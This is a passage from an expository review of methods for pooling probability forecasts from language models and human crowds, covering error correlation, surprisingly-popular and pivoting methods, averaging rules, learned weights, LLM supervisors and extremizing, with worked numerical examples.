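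Another option is to give each run a different part of the evidence. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, summarized comments on 202 Metaculus questions as three pieces of information. They gave three copies of a model either a different piece each or all three pieces. The copies' median forecasts had a log penalty of 0.517 with one piece each and 0.525 with all three (lower is better). This is weak evidence about whether dividing information helps, because models did about as well with none of it.

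**Arguing the opposite.** The closest counterpart to Herzog and Hertwig's instruction would be to have a model assume that its forecast is wrong, forecast again, and average the two. Schoenegger and colleagues asked a model for reasons for and against, but this did not test the method because the model gave only one forecast.

Asking for several estimates in one answer is cheaper, but the model can see its earlier estimates as it writes the next. In an example from Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. On problems with a calculable right answer, asking for weights along with the estimates increased the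 average error by 2.75 percentage points. These were not forecasting questions, but the results are a reason not to count five numbers in one reply as five samples.

### Copies that talk to each other

Discussion helped the Good Judgment Project's teams, so researchers have tried it with models. In Schneider and Schramm's experiment, each of the three copies read the others' forecasts and reasoning and revised its own. The log penalty of their median rose by 0.008 when the copies had different information and by 0.020 when they had the same information, but neither change was significant. With the same information, the 95% interval runs from an improvement of about 0.007 to a worsening of 0.047, so any real benefit was probably very small. Groups of three different models with the same information improved by 0.020, or about 4%.

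*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found the same contrast on other tasks. Three copies of a small model estimated how many disks were in a jar, then discussed their estimates until they agreed. For each of the three models tested, the agreed number was no more accurate than the average of the copies' first estimates, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by a factor of four to six. Copies that discussed whether a research paper deserved acceptance did not improve significantly either. Mixed groups improved on both tasks and on forecasts of the 2026 World Cup, but the researchers did not test copies on those forecasts.

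Copies of one model usually have the same knowledge and tendencies, so they can correct little in each other's answers through discussion. Discussion also makes their final answers depend on one another, so one persuasive mistake can spread to all three.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Memory and pride tend to keep a person's second guess close to the first. Herzog and Hertwig had to encourage bold second estimates by basing the chance of a prize on the better of the two. People may also fail to use the second estimate well. In *Think Twice and Then*, Herzog and Hertwig (2014) studied when people combine their two estimates and when they try to pick the better one. Separate runs of a language model have neither problem with memory or pride, and a program can always average their estimates.

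However, all of a model's runs come from the same distribution. If its centre is 70% and the evidence supports 40%, more runs will bring the average closer to 70%. The runs can agree closely and still be wrong, because close agreement shows only that there is little noise. Herzog and Hertwig's students gained more from another person's estimate than from their own second estimate, probably because other people make different mistakes. Forecasts from different models may have the same advantage. When Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions, the best one included no more than two from any one model.

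## Shared errors between models and the value of different ones

The best mix of five forecasts that Aitchison and colleagues found came from four different models. Mixing models helps when their mistakes partly cancel, so the value of another model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the models a user already has.

### Disagreement and error

As with repeated answers from one model, the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus their variance, or spread. If one model says 0.6, another says 0.8, and the event happens, this gives

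0.09 = 0.10 − 0.01

A more divided crowd can be less accurate. If the second model says 0.2 instead of 0.8, the spread rises to 0.04, but the models' mean squared error rises to 0.40, and the squared error of the average forecast rises to 0.36. Douven argues that the identity therefore doesn't prove that diversity causes accuracy, and cites forecasting data in which crowds with more spread had larger errors.

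Including models whose errors are weakly correlated should help. Douven cites evidence that human groups with less correlated probability judgments are more accurate, even after controlling for their members' accuracy. In his own test, the weights a program learned for 15 models tracked how independent their errors were, not how accurate each model was.

### Effective crowd size

Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with no bias, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one forecaster's error. With independent errors it would be 1/n times. The group is therefore worth this many independent forecasters:

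n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | Three forecasters | Ten forecasters | Unlimited forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With a correlation of 0.77, almost everything a crowd can offer comes from its first two or three members.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the idea to ten language models that judge other systems' answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

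Epidemic forecasting models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that predicted weekly Covid cases in the United States and found that they fell into a few families, with error correlations often above 0.95 within a family. Combining the models improved accuracy by 34%, compared with the 97% improvement that would have resulted if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

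### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro found the average correlation of 0.77 by subtracting the outcome from each forecast by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions, then correlating the errors for each pair of models. The three pairs had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably memorized barely changed the average, which became 0.78. Spiro concludes that the models behave like a single forecaster with some noise, and that consulting all three is barely better than consulting one.

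The measure has a flaw, however. Every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing to do with each other. Write b for the share of events that happen and s for the standard deviation of each forecaster's answers. Two forecasters who give random numbers, unrelated to each other or to the events, have errors with a correlation of

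b(1 − b) / (b(1 − b) + s²)

If 28% of events happen and the answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.2016/0.2416, or 0.83. The table gives it for other imaginary pairs with the same base rate.

| Two forecasters | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Unrelated random answers, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Unrelated random answers, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Answers of 0% or 100%, each chosen by a coin toss | 0.45 |
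| Both know every event's real chance | 1.00 |

The last pair make no mistakes, but their errors match perfectly because neither can predict which of the 70% events will not happen. A correlation of 0.77 can therefore occur whether models share many mistakes or few.

Spiro's other figures show more clearly how much the models differed. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the gap between their forecasts. The Brier scores, biases and correlations imply that this gap had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 29 for each of the other two pairs. By the identity for squared errors, a plain average of the three models' forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150. The models individually scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, so the average would have beaten the best of them by 0.011, which is about the usual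 difference between good forecasters.

The average would still have kept the models' shared lean towards yes. Correlation doesn't detect such a lean because it measures only how errors vary around their means.

Spiro also compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, attributed to Mannes and colleagues (2014). But even the coin-tossers in the table exceed that range. Two people would normally have to almost know the outcomes of yes-or-no events to get below 0.3, so the human figures probably describe another kind of judgment, such as estimates of quantities.

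A fair comparison needs individual people and individual models to forecast the same questions on the same date with the same information. It also needs a measure that removes the effect of the outcome. Researchers could correlate errors separately for events that happened and events that did not, which would give a correlation of about zero for the random forecasters. More simply, they could average the forecasts of three people and those of three models, and see which group gains more accuracy from averaging. Neither method would separate a shared mistake from a sensible response to the same evidence, but this limitation would at least apply to both people and models.

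Better evidence that models share mistakes comes from questions with no right answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Shared knowledge can't explain that agreement. On a set of mathematics problems, when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

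### Whether models repeat people's biases

Models might share errors because they learned from people who made the same errors. Spiro tested this by comparing how much models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated the probability of events on five topics, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The biases are in percentage points, and a positive number means forecasts were too high.

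| Topic | Questions before, after | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20, 11 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90, 19 | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34, 6 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
| Society | 31, 15 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 16, 8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |

Across the five topics, the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with the crowd's earlier biases (p = 0.053) and −0.28 with its later ones (p = 0.65). Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but five topics are weak evidence for it. Excluding technology, which had 16 earlier questions, lowers the correlation of 0.87 to about 0.55. The change between the two periods was also far from significant (p = 0.92).

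Here too, the models and the crowd are scored on the same outcomes, so if by chance unusually few of the 16 technology events occurred, both would look too optimistic about technology even if they shared no bias. With so few questions, luck alone can easily move the share of events that happen by 11 percentage points. Most of the questions come from the earlier period, so such a shortfall would also make the models resemble the earlier crowd more than the later one. A sounder test would measure the models' bias on one set of technology questions and the crowd's on another.

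### Choosing five forecasts from five models

Aitchison and colleagues examined which models a user should choose when limited to five forecasts. They collected three forecasts per model on each of 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, then scored all 101 ways of splitting five forecasts among five models without using any model more than three times. Always answering 50% scores 0 points, and perfect foresight scores 100. The last column shows how much lower the best team's score was when each model was excluded.

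| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained further on forecasting | 2 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Under 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | Under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest to replace. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, so any of them could replace another, while the forecasts from Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more from theirs. Aitchison and colleagues measured these differences without using outcomes, which avoids the flaw in Spiro's correlations.

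Blends of three models gave a similar result. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. That model had just over half the weight in the best blend.

These differences are small. A loss of 1.7 points means that the team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.2% lower, such as 69.2% instead of 70%. The researchers picked the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which makes the best of the 101 candidates look better than it is. They regard the ranking of the models as robust and the sizes of the differences as rough, but they calculated no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether even the ranking would hold on another 113 questions. Choosing the team on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half would have been a stronger test.

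Mixed groups also did better in Schneider and Schramm's experiment. Before any discussion, three different models had a lower log penalty than three copies of one model, by 0.024 when all members read the same information and by 0.042 when each read a different part. Discussion then widened the advantage. Individual models in the mixed groups that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested also kept some of the improvement afterwards.

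### Asking forecasters what the others will say

People share information too, and psychologists have found a way to correct for it without knowing how accurate anyone has been in the past. They ask each person for an answer and for a guess about everyone else's answers.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduced the best-known version. Most people, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, wrongly say yes. Suppose 80% of a crowd say yes and expect 95% of the crowd to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that choosing Philadelphia is a common mistake, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%. Only 80% say yes, so "no" is more popular than the crowd predicted, and the method selects this "surprisingly popular" answer.

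The method works because people who know the truth can often imagine not knowing it, while those who are wrong don't suspect that others know better. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the best answer given the available evidence if the crowd is large and its members reason ideally. Across 490 questions on state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia.

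The art prices are closest to forecasting. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price. A typical professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because voting counted the same base rate once for every voter.

A vote treats forecasts of 60% and 99% alike, whereas pivoting, a method Palley and Soll (2019) developed in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, uses the numbers themselves. Suppose public evidence about an event points to 40%, each forecaster also has private evidence that points to 70% on average, and everyone gives the two equal weight. The average forecast is 55%, and recruiting more people won't change it, because every forecast includes the same public evidence. Each forecaster's best guess of the others' average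 forecast is halfway between 40% and their own forecast, so the average guess is 47.5%.

The gap between 55% and 47.5% shows which way the private evidence points. Palley and Soll's simplest correction moves the average forecast by the size of the gap, from 55% to 62.5%. Rilling's *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) doubles the move, giving 70% here, which is the right answer for a large crowd. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits this model, doubling the move never gives a higher expected squared error than the plain average. The table converts his results for yes-or-no questions into Brier scores.

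| Questions put to people | Plain average | Simple pivot | Double pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, easiest fifth | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| Trivia, hardest fifth | 0.212 | 0.194 | 0.178 |
| Basketball, 24 games in the round of 16 | 0.190 | 0.184 | 0.179 |
| Basketball, 96 games in the round of 64 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.186 |

Pivoting helped a lot with trivia, where some people knew the answer, but much less with basketball, the only future events in the table. In experiments with biased coins, Palley and Soll also found that it helped most when the real chance of heads was near 50%, so it may do little for the many forecasting questions about unlikely events.

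### What models know about other models

*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) was the first to apply this idea to models, using the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text. The surprisingly likely answers were more accurate than the baselines on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the method should do best.

Later tests that combined several models had worse results. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items. The surprisingly popular rule and several related rules were about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote. The related rules did have 21% to 32% lower calibration error, apparently because they toned down overconfident judgments. Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to the models' shared training data.

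As part of their study, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended, 25 times each. They also asked what percentage of language models would say yes. Neither the surprisingly popular answer nor any other way of combining the votes did better than chance. But the models couldn't search for information, and their individual answers were right only 49% to 53% of the time. A voting rule can't identify an informed minority if none of the models has relevant information, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems that read the news.

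On 35 very hard expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign that a surprisingly popular answer can be more likely to be wrong. But the models got most of these questions wrong, so reversing a plain majority vote would have looked just as impressive.

Their more useful finding is that models predict one another's answers much better than they predict the truth. Predicting one another well can remove the signal the method relies on. If everyone in the Philadelphia example had correctly predicted that 80% would say yes, neither answer would have been surprisingly popular. The method needs some members to know something the others don't, and those others to misjudge the crowd.

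Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, replace the guesses with a calculation of how popular an answer should be, based on correlations between the models' answers across many questions. They prove that, in their setting, the right answer's expected lead is no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority vote. An inverted version of the rule did better than majority vote on several benchmarks, none of which involved forecasting. However, the people who knew about Harrisburg could reveal that that particular question was misleading, which correlations across a whole set of questions can't do.

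None of these experiments tested pivoting on models' probabilities for real events. It would probably fail with models that have read the same articles, because their forecasts and their guesses about one another's forecasts would differ mainly by noise, which pivoting would add to the average. It is more likely to work with agents that search separately, since one agent may find a report that the others missed.

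Even then, a user can measure the forecast based on shared information directly, by running the same model again on only the articles that every agent found, instead of asking an agent to guess. A human forecaster can't do the same, because she can't forget an article she has read. How far to move the average away from the shared-information forecast depends on how informative the other articles are, which the user would have to estimate from past questions.

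## Rules for pooling forecasts, from the plain average to learned weights

Pivoting requires an extra answer from every forecaster, while the ordinary pooling rules need only the forecasts. Even the simplest of these ordinary rules can give very different results from the same three forecasts.

### The mean, the median and the mean of log-odds

Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 2%, 10% and 60%. Their mean is 24% and their median is 10%. A third rule converts each forecast to log-odds, averages those, and converts the result back to a probability. The log-odds are −3.89, −2.20 and 0.41, and their average of −1.89 converts to 13%. The geometric mean of the odds gives the same answer. The odds are 1/49, 1/9 and 3/2, and the cube root of their product is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 13%.

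| Rule | 2%, 10% and 60% | 0.1%, 10% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 23% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Mean of log-odds | 13% | 5% |

The rule whose forecast is closest to the event's real probability has the best expected Brier score. Here that is the mean if the real probability is above about 18.5%, the median if it is below about 11.5%, and the mean of log-odds in between. Since nobody knows the real probability, the choice has to depend on what kind of forecasters these are.

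The mean suits someone who thinks one of the three forecasts is right but has no idea which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the mean, 24%. The mean also preserves coherence. If every forecaster's probabilities for a set of election candidates add up to 100%, so do the means, whereas the medians can add up to much less.

The median works well when most forecasters are sensible but a few may be wildly wrong, perhaps because they misread the question. It ignores how far the extreme forecasts are from the rest, so it also ignores a forecaster who has a good reason to be extreme.

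The mean of log-odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than the plain mean does. When the lowest forecast in the table falls from 2% to 0.1%, the plain mean barely changes, but the pooled log-odds forecast drops from 13% to 5%. That drop is justified if the forecaster has strong evidence, but not if she is merely overconfident. A single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0% unless someone else says 100%. Douven notes that advocates of this rule assume well-calibrated forecasters whose judgments are independent given the outcome. The rule also responds consistently to new evidence. If a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 arrives and all three models update correctly, the pooled odds also triple, and the forecast rises from 13% to 31%. The odds implied by the plain mean increase by a factor of only 1.9.

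### Why equal weights are hard to beat

All three rules treat forecasters equally, which seems wasteful when some have better records. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger derived the best weights for two unbiased forecasts. If the errors of forecasters A and B have standard deviations s_A and s_B and a correlation of r, the weight on A should be

(s_B² − r·s_A·s_B) / (s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)

and B gets the rest. Take two economists who forecast inflation, with typical errors of 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points.

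| Correlation of errors | Best weights on A and B | Typical error with best weights | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.92, 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.29, −0.29 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

The ideal weights gain almost nothing over equal ones when the errors are independent. They gain more when the errors are highly correlated, but then they are very sensitive to the exact correlation. As the correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.9, economist B's weight goes from slightly positive to substantially negative. After 30 forecasts, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.90, which is too wide to tell whether B's weight should be positive or negative.

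This is the usual explanation for what economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reviewed fifty years of research and found that simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should be better in theory. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data, and a median of four simple methods came sixth overall. Weights that ignore correlations have tended to do better than weights based on estimates of them. Forbidding negative weights also helps. Studies differ on whether the mean or the median is better.

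Most of that research concerns forecasts of quantities, often by statistical models, so it is only indirect evidence about the probabilities people give to events. But estimating many weights from a short record is difficult in both cases, and people's records are usually short.

### Weighting people by what they add

In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) found a way to make track records useful by measuring each person's contribution, which is how much the crowd's score falls without that person. They score forecasts on yes-or-no questions as 100 minus 100 times the Brier score, so always answering 50% gives a score of 75.

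Suppose two forecasters say 30% and 40%, a third says 80%, and the event happens. Their mean of 50% scores 75. Without the third forecaster, the mean would be 35% and would score about 58, so her contribution is about +17. If all three had said 90%, leaving any of them out would change nothing, and their contributions would be zero despite their excellent scores. The measure therefore rewards people for being right when the others are wrong. (Aitchison and colleagues used much the same idea for models when they found that a team lost most by doing without Grok 4.)

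The method drops everyone whose average contribution is negative and weights the rest in proportion to their average contributions. Budescu and Chen tested it on data from a public forecasting website where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 events, an average of about ten each. They calculated weights only for the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events. The weighted average beat both the plain average and an average weighted by people's own scores. The method also worked on professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a geopolitical tournament that ran for several years. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, it works best when training or teamwork has given the crowd some expertise for the method to identify.

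Learned weights need a longer track record when forecasters are closer in skill. Suppose the gap between two people's squared errors varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, an invented but plausible figure. If one of them is really better by 0.05 on average, it takes about 36 questions to put the average gap two standard errors from zero. If the difference is 0.01, the usual margin between good forecasters, it takes about 900, far more than most people ever answer. Volunteers on a website differ a great deal, so even short records can help there.

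For language models, as with recalibration, the limit is the supply of resolved questions that they can't have seen.

### Twelve models and 925 people

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, an early test with language models, pooled forecasts by taking their unweighted median. It put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models between October 2023 and January 2024, asking each model three times within 48 hours of a question's opening. The median of all the answers had a Brier score of 0.20, significantly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The median of the human forecasts from about the same time scored 0.19. The tournament had 925 human participants, counting anyone who answered at least one question.

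"Matched" is a loose description, because 31 questions were only enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.08 between the two crowds. That is eight times the usual gap between good forecasters.

The best single model, GPT-4, scored 0.15, better than either crowd. But this was hard to predict, since in an earlier tournament GPT-4 had not done significantly better than answering 50%. With twelve models and only 31 questions, luck probably also contributed to the top score. The median did limit the effect on the crowd forecast of the worst model, Cohere's Coral, which scored 0.38.

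### Learned weights for fifteen models

Douven also trained two aggregators to pool forecasts, using 160 older questions, and tested them on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. One was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 15 models' probabilities by a separate weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The other was a small neural network, which can also respond to combinations of forecasts. Both scored better than every individual model and every classical rule.

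| Forecast | Brier score on the 94 clean questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Formula using two models | 0.243 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |

The third row, which is not in Douven's comparison, is the score for forecasting 50% every time. The neural network did worse than this, and the logistic regression did better by only 0.009. The regression beat the mean by 0.072, but ignoring the models and always forecasting 50% would have beaten the mean by 0.063.

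Douven searched for simple formulas that imitate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. If Gemini Pro gives 70% and Claude Haiku gives 40%, the result is 57%. Because the difference must lie between -1 and 1, the formula can only produce forecasts between about 27% and 73%, which is very cautious but helped on these questions.

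Hedging would also explain why the logistic regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, although its average score was much better. A forecaster who stays near 50% scores slightly worse than a bolder one when the bolder one is right, but much better when the bolder one is wrong.

But the learned weights also improved discrimination, which hedging can't do. The mean of the 15 models separated events that happened from those that didn't no better than chance (0.498, where 0.5 is chance), while the logistic regression scored 0.633 and the neural network 0.657. With 94 questions, the standard deviation of this score by chance is about 0.06, so both results are a little over two standard deviations above 0.5. This is decent evidence that the learned weights captured some information that averaging had obscured.

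Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher forecast from those models lowered the pooled one. As with the two economists, negative weights can be correct when errors are highly correlated, but they are also easy to get wrong when estimated from a short record. Douven had about ten training questions for each weight, and some of the models had probably seen the answers to many of them. He regards this as a handicap that the aggregators overcame, and says it is still unclear whether questions the models had not seen answered would produce the same weights.

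Among the classical rules, the mean scored 0.312, the median 0.343 and the mean of log-odds 0.360 for the ten cloud models on the clean questions. This order fits the rules' assumptions, because the mean of log-odds assumes calibrated forecasters and these models were often confident and wrong.

### Pairs of weaker models

In a much larger test, the program had far less to learn. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They took ForecastBench forecasts by 70 models and put the models in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 subquestions that all its members had answered. They fitted weights on half of the subquestions and tested on the other half. In each group they set aside the model with the best test score and tried every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all.

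The learned linear rule multiplies each of the two models' probabilities by a weight, adds the products, and caps the result at 100%. The weights can't be negative, but they don't have to sum to 1. A second learned rule does the same with log-odds.

| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Groups with at least one such pair | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
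| Learned linear weights | 28.1% | 11 of 16 | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds weights | 7.5% | 8 of 16 | 91.2% |
| Plain mean | 6.2% | 8 of 16 | 65.7% |
| Mean of log-odds | 4.6% | 8 of 16 | 61.5% |

The learned linear weights also beat the plain mean for about 85% of the pairs. Estimation error is a small problem here because there are only two weights and at least 500 subquestions to fit them on, so the old puzzle of simple averages beating learned weights should not apply strongly.

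The figure of 11 groups out of 16 is the less reliable of the two main results. Peng and colleagues chose the best pair in each group by test score, from between 15 and 136 eligible pairs, so someone who had to choose a pair beforehand would do worse. The researchers also chose the strongest single model by test score, which overstates its performance too, but from no more than 18 candidates. The 28% counts all eligible pairs, so it doesn't depend on picking the best one.

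The way they split the data is also a problem. Some ForecastBench questions combine two events, and their subquestions ask whether both will happen, only the first, and so on. Peng and colleagues assigned subquestions to the two halves at random, so closely related ones can fall on both sides. Two weights can't memorize many answers, but a random split also ensures that about the same share of events happen in each half, which may not hold for next month's questions. In separate analyses of politics and finance, they kept each question's subquestions together, and the learned weights still did well in finance. But the strongest models there scored between 0.210 and 0.247, close to the score for always forecasting 50%, so they were easy to beat.

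One difficulty is that weights that don't have to add up to 1 can raise or lower forecasts overall as well as pool them. In one group of older models, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23, so if both models say 60%, the pooled forecast is 41%. This rule scored 0.152, against 0.180 for the strongest single model, but it cut forecasts by about a third on average, which corrects for leaning towards yes as much as it pools the forecasts. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In the seven groups that include Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, they add up to about 1, and the gains are smaller.

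Results for the learned log-odds rule support this reading. The rule has as many weights, but it can only make forecasts more or less extreme. It can never turn two forecasts of 60% into 41%, because positive weights keep the result above 50%. It hardly improved on the plain mean in the share of pairs that matched the strongest model. In the group with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, linear weights did better than log-odds weights for all 28 pairs.

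To control for this, Peng and colleagues corrected each weaker model separately with Platt scaling, whose constant term can remove a bias towards yes, and took the best corrected model in each group. That model matched or beat the strongest uncorrected model in 7 of the 16 groups, so recalibration alone helps a lot. But it matched the best learned pair in only 2 groups, which suggests that pooling adds a further benefit.

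The control favours the pairs because there are more pairs than single models to choose the best from, and because the strongest model never received a correction. Correcting that model would show whether two weaker models can replace it, or can do so only when an obvious fault in its forecasts is left uncorrected. Requiring the weights in the linear rule to sum to 1 would also help separate the effect of combining forecasts from the effect of correcting them.

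Adding models did not help much. With three models in the pool, 12 of the 16 groups had a combination that caught up with the strongest model, but with four or five the number fell back to 11, even though larger pools offer more combinations to try. The savings were also limited, since only 2 of the 16 groups had a successful pair whose combined list price per input token was below the strongest model's.

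A user with a few hundred resolved questions can easily test these pooling rules. The baseline should be the plain mean, corrected for its overall bias, with the correction fitted on earlier questions and the result scored on later ones. If learned weights can't beat that baseline, most of their apparent advantage over the uncorrected mean came from recalibration.

### A language model as the aggregator

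Every rule so far uses only the forecast probabilities. A language model can also read the reasoning behind them, as the leader of a human team would, and decide which forecasts to trust. Alur and colleagues tried three versions of this approach, including the AIA Forecaster's searching supervisor.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
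| Supervisor that only reads the forecasts and reasoning | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |

Picking the best forecast was hardly better than using a single forecast without pooling, which scored 0.1199 in the same test. This is partly because picking one forecast gives up the benefit of averaging. To make up for that, the picker would have to identify the better forecasts reliably, and it evidently couldn't. The supervisor that only read could give a probability between the individual forecasts, but it still did worse than the mean.

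The supervisor that searched did best, but it beat the mean by only 0.0015. The mean comes from a separate test in which a single forecast scored 0.1182, compared with 0.1199 in the supervisor's test, so the lead is smaller than the difference between the two baselines. The method is also partly an average, since the system uses the mean when the supervisor is unsure. Searching made the supervisor clearly better than the ones that didn't search, and perhaps slightly better than the mean.

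There is reason to expect search to matter, because new evidence can move a supervisor's forecast outside the range of the forecasts in the pool. An average always stays within that range, so on a yes-or-no question it can't be more accurate than the most accurate forecast in the pool. The supervisor that searched beat all ten forecasts on 3.8% of the questions, and the one that only read did so on 0.6%.

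Human groups have a mixed record at the same task. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite studies in which discussion led people to copy one another and lose accuracy. They also cite studies in which small groups talked until they agreed, and the average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of a larger crowd of people who answered alone. In the successful procedure, each member makes a private estimate before hearing from the others, and so has something to contribute to the discussion.

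Their mixed groups of language models followed the same procedure, exchanging messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. The models were small, and the groups' improvement on the World Cup was measured on only 44 results (12 group winners and 32 knockout matches).

The experiment with disks in a jar helps explain why discussion helped. In one condition, the models saw one another's estimates but could not discuss them. Their revised estimates improved, but by less than after a discussion, so some of the benefit of discussion could not have come from pooling numbers.

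That seems to conflict with the failure of the supervisor that read everyone's reasoning. The difference is probably that the ten AIA forecasts came from runs of one system. Both Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues and Schneider and Schramm found that copies of a model gain little from discussion. A supervisor reading ten similar arguments gets little information beyond what is already in the average, unless it also looks something up. Members of the Good Judgment Project's teams knew different things and could look up whatever they disagreed about. An experiment would come closer to what those teams did if it gave a supervisor with search tools the forecasts of several different models, and compared the supervisor's forecast with their plain mean on the same questions.

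## Extremizing a combined forecast

The right probability sometimes lies outside the range of the forecasts in the pool. An average always falls within that range, but extremizing can move it outside by pushing it further from 50% or from the base rate.

### Two forecasters who both say 70%

Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters each give an event a 50% chance, read about it, and move to 70%. Their average is 70%, but the right combined forecast depends on what they read.

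If two forecasters start at 50% and each moves to 70% after reading the same article, the second forecast adds nothing and the combined forecast should be 70%. If each found a separate piece of evidence, and the two pieces are independent given the outcome, their likelihood ratios multiply. Each piece alone moves the odds from 1 to 1 up to 7 to 3, so both together move the odds to 49 to 9, or 84%. The combined log odds are then twice the average of the two forecasts' log odds.

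Whoever combines the forecasts often doesn't know what the forecasters read. One compromise is to multiply the log-odds by √3, which gives 81%. The table shows how much higher the expected Brier score is for each answer than for the right answer.

| What they read | Right answer | Cost of saying 70% | Cost of saying 81% | Cost of saying 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 84% | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0 |
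| The same article | 70% | 0 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

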